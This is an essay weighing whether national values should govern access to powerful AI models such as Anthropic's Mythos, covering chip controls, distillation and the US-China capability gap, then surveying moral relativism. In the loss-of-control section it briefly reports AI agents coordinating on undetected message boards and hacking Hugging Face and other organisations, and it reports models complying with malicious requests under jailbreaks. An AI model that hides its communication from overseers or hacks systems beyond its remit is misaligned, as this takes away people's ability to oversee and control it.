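# Should national values decide who gets access to powerful AI, and does moral relativism rule this out?

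## What access to powerful AI means and who controls it today

Differential access to AI means giving some states, companies or people greater or earlier use of the most capable AI systems than others. These systems, called "powerful AI" here, can do most expert intellectual work or give their holder a large advantage in war, hacking or policing. Some governments, AI companies and writers hold that a country's values should count in deciding who gets them. A common reply is that nobody is entitled to rank one country's values above another's.

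The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited several months in 2026 for a decision about access to a powerful AI model. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds weaknesses in software by itself and works out how to attack them. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, and turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could repair their own products first.

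A model like Mythos 5 could help an agency like ENISA find holes in European networks before criminals do, but it could also help its user break into other people's networks, so someone had to decide whether to grant access. In this case, the decision fell to Anthropic, a private company, with the US government closely involved. Anthropic offered access in late May, after lobbying from the EU. The two sides then negotiated terms, including how far Anthropic could see into European systems while the agency used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original.

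La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to give Beijing access to Mythos at a meeting in Singapore in April, and that they refused. The request did not come officially from the Chinese government, though such conversations often prepare the way for formal diplomacy.

Brussels was granted late and partial access to Mythos, and Beijing was refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would like governments allied with the United States to have Mythos for the defence of democracies, and has warned against using it undemocratically or against citizens, Mediafax reports. His explanation is at least partly about values, but it can't fully account for who got access, since Britain and most EU states are American allies and still went without the newest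 version.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" can mean owning the chips, holding a model's weights, using the model through a monitored service, or knowing how to build one. Whether the provider can later withdraw access matters most for a decision like Anthropic's.

Training a large AI model or running it for many users requires chips, and a few firms control the supply. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity ("compute"), and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Governments with authority over such firms can impose export controls, which require a licence before listed goods go to foreign buyers, and the United States does this for its best chips. These controls can block future shipments, but a government can't easily recover chips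 already sold, and some chips are smuggled. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. US rules also generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to some screening, according to Epoch AI. This access is easier to withdraw because the data centre's owner can end the rental.

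A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model in private. The developer decides who gets the weights for as long as it keeps them secret. Some developers publish theirs, which makes the model "open-weight". They can't reverse that decision, because they can't recall the copies, and users can train away the built-in safeguards. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did not block work on offensive cyber operations even without such retraining, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks it unlikely that China's most powerful models will stay freely downloadable.

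In a monitored service, the developer keeps the model's weights on machines it controls, and users send it requests. The developer can log or refuse those requests, or close the account. ENISA has this kind of access, which the developer can withdraw overnight. In June, the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' use of two models (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). ENISA then lost access, while Cisco and some other early testers kept the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

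Offering a model as a service also makes partial access possible. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's scanning tool, which runs Mythos over code the customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never handles the model's raw output. Anthropic has also widened direct access in steps. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). By the start of December it had opened Mythos 5.2 to security teams in the American public sector that pass its checks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

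Those left out lose something real. Participants in the pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July, and the contractor Booz Allen told of one analyst who reviewed eight live systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months. (Anthropic has not published how severe the 129,000 were, or how many anyone has fixed.)

Know-how is harder to locate because it is spread across people's heads, published papers and the working habits of laboratories, and nobody controls all of it. An employer can pay people to stay and a government can make it hard for them to leave, but neither can take away what they know. So far, the people with this know-how have mostly stayed in America. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, cites a finding that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still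 at one in 2025.

A developer can turn ordinary account access into something like a set of weights through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, credits large-scale distillation and loopholes in the chip controls for much of the Chinese labs' closeness to American ones. Anthropic competes with those labs and wants tighter rules, so its account of how much they owe to copying deserves some caution. But distillation is a standard technique, and it limits the protection that revoking access provides, because closing an account does not recover what the user has already copied.

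### Who has what in December 2026

The strongest models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind them. Estimates of the gap vary depending on who measures it and what they measure.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's testing body, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks ranging from mathematics to cyber skills. The lag is shorter when open-weight models are compared with closed ones regardless of country, averaging four months from January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the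 most capable open-weight model at its release, but that it was still behind the American frontier.

Some reports put the United States and China almost level. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as almost gone, after Kimi K3 passed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at only 2.7 percent.

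Neither figure shows parity in the abilities that worry governments. British and American testers found Kimi K3 far behind on offensive cyber tasks, the skill that made Mythos a problem, although CAISI cautions that its cyber estimate for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a lag of several months. Epoch's four-month lag came to 8 points on an index where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, or about 5 percent. La Nación reports that some American officials thought in May that the newest US models had extended the lead to between nine months and a year, while others recalled how quickly Chinese labs had caught up before.

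If the pattern since 2023 holds, refusing a rival state access to a particular model mostly just delays that state, because its own laboratories will reach a similar level within about a year, and sometimes much sooner.

The gap in chips is far wider. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's big AI data centres, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and as Qian points out, its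 laboratories are held back by a lack of advanced chips and memory rather than a lack of power.

It is a little more accurate to say that American companies control powerful AI than that America does. Five of them held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic drew up the first list of users for its Mythos model. In April, officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe spoke to Politico about the model. Only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test anything, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico that he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were making such choices.

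### What "national values" can mean

A country's "values" can mean what its public believes, what its rulers aim for, what its institutions allow, or what its AI developers do. People arguing about access easily shift from one meaning to another.

Anthropic's policy paper mostly separates its views on the Chinese people, the Chinese Communist Party, authoritarian institutions and Chinese AI laboratories. The company says it deeply respects the Chinese people but objects to the aims of the party, which it accuses of using AI to censor speech, hack foreign governments and police ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. It also argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove that dependence. The paper reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. It also reports that, under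 a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

All of this could be accurate and still not add up to a single verdict on "Chinese values". A laboratory that publishes no safety tests may be short of staff or in a hurry, and its silence is poor evidence of what the Party intends. A public can detest a policy that its institutions give it no means of stopping. (The same goes for the United States, where Anthropic and the government that ordered it to cut off foreigners plainly did not agree about everything.)

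Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, does not share the values of China's censors, though American policy treats companies like his as arms of the state. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu argues that everyone should have the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply, and says he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to bring that about. In the same post, he breaks off a remark about communism because he worries that it won't get past the censors.

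### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse, in this debate, means deliberately using AI for serious wrongs such as mass repression, aggression or mass-casualty attacks. A government that ran Mythos against a neighbour's power grid would be misusing it. If a well-meaning security team applied a faulty repair that Mythos had drafted and brought down a hospital's network, that would be an accident. Loss of control means that the system does what no person told it to do. Business Standard reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had coordinated on undetected message boards and hacked the research platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its own models had hacked three organisations.

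An argument about values applies mainly to misuse, where the user's aims produce the harm. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened inside companies in a democracy, and nobody there appears to have wanted them. Developers' practices do affect accidents and loss of control, since a laboratory that skips its tests will have more of both. But that is a reason to examine the laboratory's testing, wherever it is, because an outsider can learn rather little about it from the beliefs of the surrounding public or the aims of its government.

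### The two questions

Moral relativism has several versions, but it is roughly the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a moral framework, such as a culture's, and that no framework is correct for everyone. People who invoke it against restrictions on AI usually want to make a stronger claim, that all value systems are equally good and so nobody may prefer one to another.

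Whether national values should decide who gets access to powerful AI is a separate question from whether moral relativism rules this out. If relativism fails as an objection, a person may say that a government which jails its critics has, in that respect, worse values than one which doesn't. That judgment doesn't settle who should have Mythos. Anyone who wants to refuse that government access must still define what they mean by values, show that values in that sense predict misuse, and show that refusal would prevent enough misuse to justify leaving vulnerabilities unrepaired. They must also explain who gave them the authority to refuse. Even if some applicants are more trustworthy than others, nationality may not be good evidence of which ones they are.

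## The argument that governments with worse values would misuse AI more

People who want to keep powerful AI away from certain governments usually make their case in a sentence or two. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Some governments have worse values than others.
2. Those governments are likelier to use powerful AI for serious wrongs.
3. Access to powerful AI adds to the harm they can do.
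4. Restricting their access prevents enough of that harm, at an acceptable cost.
5. Someone has the standing to restrict it.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. If all value systems are equally good, the first premise is false. A government may hold contemptible views on marriage and religion but have no plans that a better AI model would advance. A police state that already reads its citizens' messages with older software may gain little from a newer model. A state that can't buy from one country may buy from another, steal or copy what it needs, or build its own ("substitution"). And even where refusing access would work, a company in San Francisco may have no right to refuse.

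### How AI could replace the people who carry out repression

The second and third premises rest mostly on the claim that a ruler needs many people to help him silence his opponents. Some have to listen to telephone calls, others have to make arrests, and if a crowd gathers, soldiers have to be willing to fire on it. Any of these people can refuse, warn the victim, or join the other side. The ruler must therefore keep paying them and avoid giving orders that too many of them would find unbearable, which limits how cruel he can be.

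AI could do much of this work instead. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes a system that reads all of a country's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. It also describes armed drone swarms large enough to follow every citizen. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner imagined robotic soldiers and police that obey a single leader perfectly, which would end coups and popular uprisings.

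A ruler's aims matter more when nobody is in a position to refuse his orders. Two rulers with very different aims may behave similarly if their police refuse orders beyond a certain point. If both rulers get machines that will carry out any order, their behavior will reflect the full difference in their aims. This is why someone willing to sell tractors to a dictator may still object to selling him AI chips.

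*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, presents an early version of this argument and adds an economic step. A leader who fears revolt can give people things they want or frighten them. Frightening them has been expensive because police and militias expect a share of the proceeds. If machines make it cheap, even a leader who is not especially cruel has a reason to spend less on benefits for the public and more on surveillance.

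Autocracies often fall because people stop cooperating. The economist Kling, in *1984 finally has arrived*, quotes a count of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests brought down ten of them, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. These 29 endings, about two thirds of the total, are of a kind that generally needs soldiers who hold their fire or officials who report the real result. The count doesn't show how many of the 29 regimes would have survived if obedient machines had replaced those people, but it does suggest that AI could close off a common way for autocracies to end.

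One objection to this argument is that surveillance systems make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that these mistakes hurt autocrats politically, because innocent people who are flagged grow resentful and the security services get too many false leads. Suppose a state screens a billion people, 100,000 of whom are organising against it, and its system wrongly flags one loyal person in every hundred. Even if it catches every real opponent, it will also flag about ten million loyal citizens, or a hundred for each opponent. Better AI would lower the error rate, and a government with fully automated police could withstand more public anger than one that still relied on conscripts. The objection is therefore strongest while governments use AI for surveillance but still need people to make arrests.

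Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Kling's post, is that a ruler who needs his generals less will need his engineers and programmers more, and some rulers will fail to control them. That seems right, but a few hundred engineers are easier to watch and reward than a few hundred thousand policemen.

The mechanism also assumes that the AI will obey. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei contradicts himself on this point, because he warns that AI in general may escape human control but treats the same systems as dependable tools of the state when he discusses China. Amodei's position is a little more consistent than that, because he says that Chinese projects may lose control of their systems, and that if they don't, they will be able to use them against democracies.

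The same mechanism could operate in democracies. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Amodei that democracy has also depended on governments needing large numbers of people to run the economy, fight and carry out orders. He argues that AI may end this need everywhere. If he is right, the aims of whoever is in charge will matter more in every country, but this doesn't establish which countries have the wrong people in charge.

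### Who makes the argument, and what they want

The best-known advocates agree that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China in AI. They give noticeably different reasons.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the most weight on values. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, quoted in Fortune (2024), he described only two options: AI led by the United States and its allies, who would spread its benefits, or AI controlled by those who "don't share our values" and would use it to entrench and expand their power. But a country can have different values from America's without having worse ones, and many harmless countries would fail Altman's test. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted an undertone in the article that the government should trust the AI industry to regulate itself.

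Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. He wants societies to keep experimenting, competing and correcting their mistakes, and he fears that a dictator with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would fix one set of answers for good. He denies that he is worried just because "our values are better". His reason for keeping the Chinese Communist Party from winning would hold even if its current values were no worse than anyone else's. He also gives a long list of the Party's crimes, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, but admits that he doesn't know what it intends.

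Amodei restates the enforcer argument from his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), and ranks the actors who worry him by their access to AI, their existing political power and any history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. Only the history of repression has much to do with values. North Korea, which he considers more repressive than most, hardly worries him here because it has no significant AI industry. He wants to stop all sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Party.

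By September 2026, Amodei wanted American companies to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But he argues, in a passage that Bauschard discusses, that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects would overtake them. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be checked.

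Anthropic's paper of May 2026 directs the argument at a regime and sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. To reach it, the company asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI. It had made a similar case to the US Senate the previous December, when Chhabra (2025) testified that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant "controllable factor" that could let the Party catch up. "Controllable" here means that restrictions have the best chance of working on chips, which is a claim about supply chains and would be just as true if the buyer had good values.

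AI companies gain commercially from some of these restrictions. Chip controls hold back the Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, rules against distillation protect their models from being copied at low cost, and a policy of exporting American AI would help sell their products. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Companies' positions differ with their commercial interests. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and distillation in July 2026. A day later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which makes its money by reaching as many people as possible, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against a future run by a few companies and governments.

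None of this shows that Amodei is wrong, and he includes AI companies in his list of threats. But people who don't sell AI should check his company's estimates of how much harm a restriction would prevent and how little it would cause.

### Conquest, imitation and permanent rule

Talk of "winning the AI race" mixes three different fears about China: that it would conquer or dominate other states, that other countries would admire its success and copy its politics, and that the Communist Party would use AI to make itself impossible to remove at home. Proving one would not prove either of the others.

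Anyone arguing that conquest is likely would have to show that China's rulers want it and that a lead in AI would make it possible. Sceptics can cite a fair amount of evidence against the first claim. China has one acknowledged military base abroad, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. China also spends about half as large a share of its national income on its armed forces as the United States does, and it has an unconditional policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

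Sceptics sometimes add that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border, which is false, since a Chinese fleet fought a kingdom in Sri Lanka in the 15th century. Even if it were true, it would prove little, because a state can conquer a great deal by attacking one neighbour after another. The People's Republic has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, though the last of those wars was in 1979.

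Taiwan is the hardest case for the sceptics. The Chinese government regards the island as part of China, separated by an unfinished civil war, so an invasion would be little evidence that Beijing wants to rule Brazil or Norway. But an invasion would still be an attack on millions of people who govern themselves. It would also threaten the chipmaker TSMC, quickly affecting countries far from Asia.

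A country's peaceful record is weak evidence of restraint if it has lacked the means to fight far from home. A European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with a tiny army, but three years later it took most of what remained of Spain's empire. The same reasoning applies to whichever state gets powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, who supports the chip controls, thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

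Whether an AI lead would make conquest possible is a very uncertain technical question. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker with such a lead, because a powerful enough AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He also argues that only comparable AI could defend against AI, and that a leader whose models design better models might gain a permanent lead. Bauschard replies that a model that scores well on tests isn't enough to field drones, because someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the machines to the battlefield.

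The claim that other governments would imitate China's political model needs evidence of governments that changed their aims after watching China succeed. Anthropic says that China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, and that the political systems in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for its use. The exports matter because they give rulers the means to follow their opponents, but a ruler who buys cameras for that purpose already wanted to follow them. Sales of Chinese AI are also poor evidence of imitation, since customers may choose it because it is cheap.

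If the enforcer argument is sound, a government with no foreign ambitions could still use AI to make its rule permanent. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. This objection works against anyone who assumes a repressive government will attack other countries, but it doesn't address the fear of permanent rule, which is a fear for the country's own people. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. But anyone who restricts AI for their sake has to consider that the restriction also affects their hospitals and universities.

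The advocates differ over this third fear. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. That would leave the Party in power. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from within, and he raises the possibility that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. Both men want to stay well ahead of China, but Beijing would have much more to fear from Amodei's use of the lead. Trying to prevent a war by staying ahead could also help start one. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage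 became durable.

Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the strategy of an allied lead an "entente". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark rejects it as contrary to America's own security interests, regardless of the two countries' ethics. So a person can accept everything Amodei says about the Party and still oppose his policy.

### The version about the distant future

Some people who think mainly about the distant future make a more ambitious version of the argument. They suppose that the values of whichever country leads when AI becomes powerful enough could determine how people live for centuries or longer.

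This version of the argument gives little weight to the usual complaints about China, because the persecution of minorities in this century, terrible as it is, affects very few people compared with the trillions who may one day live. Repression might even ease once the rulers had nothing left to fear, although entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed. The main worry is that moral progress would stop. Over recent centuries, open argument helped people in many societies give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals. Under a party that could never lose power, future people might live in comfort and still miss most of what a freer society would have discovered.

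This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's point about correcting mistakes. Both assume that American institutions would still work after powerful AI arrives, which is doubtful if AI removes the need for ordinary people's cooperation. Taiwan also shares much of the mainland's culture but is a liberal democracy, which suggests that "Chinese values" is the wrong name for the problem and that the worry is about how the mainland is governed.

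In the forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) complains that Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner treat the preference for an American lead as an axiom. Tomás B. is a citizen of neither China nor the United States, and asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under AI loyal to either government. The complaint is partly unfair, because the enforcer argument is a reason to fear a dictator with powerful AI. But the three men say much less about why a foreigner should feel safe with an American government that has such AI.

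Readers of the post argued that Chinese censorship would make it harder for the world to hear about accidents and reckless decisions, and that American courts, newspapers and voters might stop somebody who tried to seize power. One reader thought China would share the wealth from AI more equally. Another replied that Xi Jinping has spoken against "welfarism", and that American voters get regular chances to change course. These reasons are mostly predictions about institutions that evidence could disprove, and hardly any of them depends on whose moral beliefs are closer to the truth.

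One reply is that the usual choice is between a China that is three to six months behind America in AI and one that is six to 12 months behind. Hardly anyone gets to choose which of the two countries has AI. Someone who favours a restriction therefore has to explain what the extra months are worth, and can't do that just by judging one civilisation better than the other.

### From "they are bad" to "they must not have it"

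Much of the argument also depends on what leading in AI means, which its advocates often leave vague. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States must keep up with China, points out that a country can be ahead in test scores, hacking, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or everyday use, and that no country need be ahead in all of them. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. He would ask whether the advantage works outside the laboratory, can defeat the other side's defences, and will outlast the next model release.

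Anthropic meets this demand in one place. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, the Party would have had its hacking abilities before anyone else and could have used them to get further into American infrastructure. This example includes a specific capability, victim and period of danger, so a critic has more to dispute than in the general claim that "a Chinese lead would be a grave danger".

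In everyday debate, people tend to reduce the five premises to "they are bad, so they must not have it". Amodei comes close to this when he compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Most readers will agree that nobody should sell North Korea nuclear weapons, and the comparison leads them to think the same about chips, although chips also run hospitals and laboratories. The example also suits its purpose poorly, because North Korea built its own nuclear weapons without anyone selling it a finished bomb. Refusing was surely still right, since it probably delayed North Korea by years, but the short version leaves out whether a refusal gains enough time and what its downsides are. It also makes no distinction between a request for 100,000 chips and a request for a list of security holes in one Chinese hospital's network.

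People who reject the short version can make the same mistake in reverse. If they deny that any government's values are worse than another's, they may conclude that the whole case fails. Their objection would weaken Aschenbrenner's case less than Altman's, because Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know which values are right. But his case still depends on the claim that a society ought to be able to find and correct its mistakes, and a thorough relativist may reject that too.

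## What moral relativism claims and how well it is supported

People use "moral relativism" to mean several different claims that are easily confused. Suppose an 85-year-old widow can no longer live alone, and her son has a spare room. In one society, almost everyone thinks he would be wrong to put her in a care home. Almost everyone in another society finds this acceptable, as long as the home is decent and he visits.

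- Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies disagree deeply about morals. In the widow's case, it means that the two societies have different ideas of what a son owes his mother, and would still disagree if they had the same incomes and the same care homes.
- Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral truth depends on a framework. "He ought to take her in" is true relative to the first society's framework and false relative to the second's, and there is no further fact about which framework is correct.
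- Normative relativism is the claim that one ought not to judge or interfere with people who live by other moral frameworks. People in the first society ought not to condemn a son in the second, or try to stop him.
- The equal-validity thesis is the stronger claim that all value systems are equally good. The two societies' ideas about old age are exactly as good as each other, and as good as everyone else's.

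A person can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. For example, an anthropologist can accurately report that the two societies disagree and still think one of them is mistaken.

Metaethical relativism doesn't imply normative relativism either, although many people assume it does. If moral truth depends on a framework, then so does the truth of "we ought to leave other societies alone", and some frameworks include a duty to correct outsiders. Gowans makes this point in *Moral Relativism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, revised June 2026), and Bernard Williams thought the step from relativism to universal tolerance was confused. Some supporters of normative relativism reject the equal-validity thesis. Someone may want outsiders to keep quiet about the widow because outsiders usually understand too little, and that reason would hold even if one society did treat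 its old people worse.

Authors use the terms differently. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman uses "normative moral relativism" for the view that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, which is not a claim about tolerance.

### The case for relative truth

The usual argument for metaethical relativism starts from persistent disagreements. Suppose two societies disagree about whether a son should take his elderly mother into his home. Both know how old people fare in care homes and in crowded flats, and neither has made a logical error. One gives more weight to what a son owes the mother who raised him, and the other to his freedom to lead his own life. If no further evidence would settle the disagreement, the relativist infers that there is probably no further fact to discover, and that each side is right by its own framework.

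This is an inference to the best explanation, and there are other possible explanations. A moral sceptic may agree that nobody can settle the dispute but conclude only that nobody knows the answer. An expressivist, who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, may conclude that neither side was saying anything true or false. Relativists reply that their view, unlike these two, allows that the son can be wrong about what he owes his mother and can't make it permissible to leave her in a home just by deciding that it is.

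Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. He thought that one important class of moral judgements, those about what a particular person ought or ought not to have done, makes sense only in relation to such an agreement. In his view, these judgements imply that the person has reasons that could move him to act, and he is likely to have those reasons only if he is a party to the agreement.

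Harman compared "wrong" with "large". A dog may be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison in mind. In a 1996 book with Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued against him, he used the example of motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further physical fact about whether she is really moving. People talked about motion for thousands of years without realising that it is relative, so the fact that they usually talk about morality as if it were absolute is weak evidence against relativism.

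The idea of an agreement also explains why most people think it is much worse to injure someone than to fail to help him, which is otherwise puzzling. Most people would not, for example, let a surgeon cut up one patient to save five others. Harman pointed out that a bargain between the strong and the weak would produce roughly this pattern. Everyone benefits from a rule against injury, but a strict rule of mutual aid would require the rich and powerful to give more help than they received, so they would accept only a weaker one.

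Many philosophers reject Harman's premise about reasons, because they think a person can have a duty that he has no motive to perform. Harman also accepted the awkward consequence that it sounds odd to say Hitler ought not to have ordered mass murder, because Hitler was so far outside any agreement with us. But he thought we could still call Hitler evil, so even this version of relativism allows us to judge an outsider harshly.

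David Wong's book *Natural Moralities* (2006) defends a more moderate view, which he calls pluralistic relativism. He starts from an experience he calls moral ambivalence, in which a person disagrees with someone about a moral question, sees that the other person is being reasonable, and becomes less sure that only one of them can be right. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong thinks this happens because the two people have the same basic values but rank them differently.

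He then argues that morality's purpose is to help people cooperate and live well as individuals, and that facts about human beings limit how it can do this. People everywhere are partly selfish, so a morality that relied on pure altruism would fail, and any adequate one must include some norm of returning good for good. People also learn to make and carry out plans largely from those who raise them, so any adequate morality must support something like family life. These requirements exclude many moralities, but more than one can satisfy them. Within these limits, a group's own priorities determine what is morally true for its members.

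On Wong's view, more than one morality can be true, but not every morality is. Both answers about the widow could be true, each in its own society. But a rich society that let its old people starve would probably fail his test, even if its members sincerely approved, because they would be giving nothing back to the people who had raised them.

Wong's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that many people feel the ambivalence Wong starts from, but finds his argument from human nature powerful without it. A more serious challenge is that somebody who believes in a single true morality can accept most of what Wong says, because one general principle, such as "look after those who looked after you", can require different things in different circumstances. Wong replies that groups may rank values differently even when their circumstances are the same. That leaves a narrow disagreement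 between him and his opponents. The British philosopher Philippa Foot started from the opposing side and reached a position close to his. She thought that some moral disputes have only relative answers, but that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong in a way that is not relative.

### Objections and replies

In *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), James Rachels objected that disagreement doesn't show there is no truth. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody concludes that its shape depends on culture.

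A careful relativist agrees that disagreement alone proves nothing. But she points out that we can explain why people thought the earth was flat and name the evidence that would have corrected them, while neither side in the widow's case can point to such a mistake by the other. Critics answer that people often can identify such mistakes in other moral disputes. Slaveholders, for example, had money at stake and believed false things about the people they enslaved. Gowans cautions that it is harder than it looks to show that self-interest caused a moral disagreement. The argument from disagreement therefore seems fairly strong for disputes like the one over the care of parents and weak for disputes like the one over slavery.

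A related worry is that relativism defeats itself. Philosophers have long disagreed about relativism, so if lasting disagreement rules out objective truth, there should be no objective truth about relativism either. Some relativists accept this and say that their theory, too, is true only in some frameworks. Others say that disputes about the nature of morality can be settled in a way that basic moral disputes can't, but they then have to explain why.

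The second objection that Rachels made famous is that if right and wrong depend on a society's standards, a reformer who opposes those standards seems to be wrong by definition. By the same reasoning, abolishing slavery was a change but not an improvement. Relativists reply that a society's deepest standards may condemn what most of its members do. Frederick Douglass and other American abolitionists, for example, quoted the Declaration of Independence against their opponents. On this view, Douglass could be right by American standards even though most Americans disagreed with him.

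That reply works for Douglass, but it requires something in the local standards that the reformer can appeal to. A dissenter who rejects the society's deepest standards is still mistaken on this account. Harman's version is especially vulnerable to this objection, because a few powerful people may have dictated the terms of the agreement. The weak may have been prudent to accept those terms, but it is hard to see why that would make them right. Wong's version is less vulnerable, since a morality may fail his test even if every powerful person in the society endorses it.

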